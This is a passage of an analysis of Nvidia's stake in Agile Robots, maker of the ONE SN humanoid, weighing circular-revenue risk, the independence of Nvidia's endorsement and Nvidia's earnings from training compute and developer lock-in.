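Nvidia supplies the ONE SN's computer and much of its software, and now also owns shares in the robot's maker. Such arrangements worry some investors because part of the investment can come back as orders. If a chip maker invests $100 million in a customer that spends $80 million of it on chips, the chip maker reports $80 million in sales that its own money paid for, and demand looks stronger than it is. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a buyer. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent money to their customers, and had to write off billions when many of those customers went bankrupt.

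The usual reply is that robot makers need money years before they make a profit, and that a supplier that knows the technology may recognise a promising company earlier than a bank would. It also matters who sets the price and who ends up buying the product. SoftBank led this round, not Nvidia, and a university that buys a ONE SN with a research grant is spending money that did not come from Nvidia.

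The sums involved in this robot are too small for the worry to matter much. The computers for the whole 2027 plan would cost $3 million to $6 million, or 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the round. Nvidia's revenue exceeded $200 billion in its last financial year, or about $6 million every quarter of an hour. If Nvidia invested $50 million in Agile Robots, it would have to sell the company about 16,700 modules at the 2025 price to bring in that much revenue, and its profit would be smaller. That is more modules than the Fürstenfeldbruck factory could use in a year and a half at full capacity.

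The concern is more serious for the industry as a whole, because Nvidia has invested in several of its own customers. It also backs NEURA, and China Money Network's *Agility Robotics Leads $2.5 Billion Merger for Warehouse Humanoids Race* (2026) lists Nvidia and SoftBank among the backers of Agility Robotics, one of the first companies to adopt the Jetson Thor. If humanoids sell badly, Nvidia could lose money on all of these investments at once.

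Nvidia's stake in Agile Robots also makes its recommendation of the ONE SN less independent. Nvidia presented the robot as its reference humanoid on 21 October, and Agile Robots announced the investment 22 days later. The two companies were probably already negotiating when they appeared together in Berlin. The robot may still be a good choice for research, but because Nvidia is a part-owner, laboratories have reason to look for independent tests.

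Nvidia can earn more from the processors laboratories use to train the robot than from the computer inside it. Training the whole-body controller SONIC, for example, took 128 processors running for seven days, or 21,504 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $64,500, as much as 21 Jetson modules. If 100 laboratories each trained one such controller, they would spend more than the computers for all 2,000 robots would cost. Most laboratories will probably adapt an existing model, which is much cheaper. They would pay the rent to a cloud provider, which has to buy its processors from Nvidia.

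Agile Robots itself is a customer for this kind of computing. Enki AI's *Agile Robots AI Infrastructure Strategy* calls it the anchor customer of Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia's billion-euro data centre in Germany. The article is not very reliable, as it dates SoftBank's 2021 investment to 2025. It also doesn't include how much Agile Robots pays, but a company that trains large robot models could easily spend more on computing in a year than the $6 million for 2,000 onboard computers.

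Laboratories will also buy Nvidia hardware to run the simulator and the training workflows on site. If they spent $10,000 on Nvidia graphics cards for each robot, the total would be $10 million to $20 million, more than three times the value of the computers in the robots.

Nvidia earns no licence fees from the open software, but the software makes such purchases more likely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that more than two million developers used its robotics software and that over 7,000 customers had adopted the Jetson Orin, the predecessor of the Jetson Thor. A doctoral student who learns Isaac Lab on a ONE SN will probably want to use it later in a job at a car maker or a robot company. Nvidia also gains if Agile Robots becomes more valuable. A 1 per cent stake would be worth $85 million at the current valuation, so a 10 per cent rise in the valuation would add $8.5 million, more than Nvidia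 would receive for the computers in 2,000 robots.
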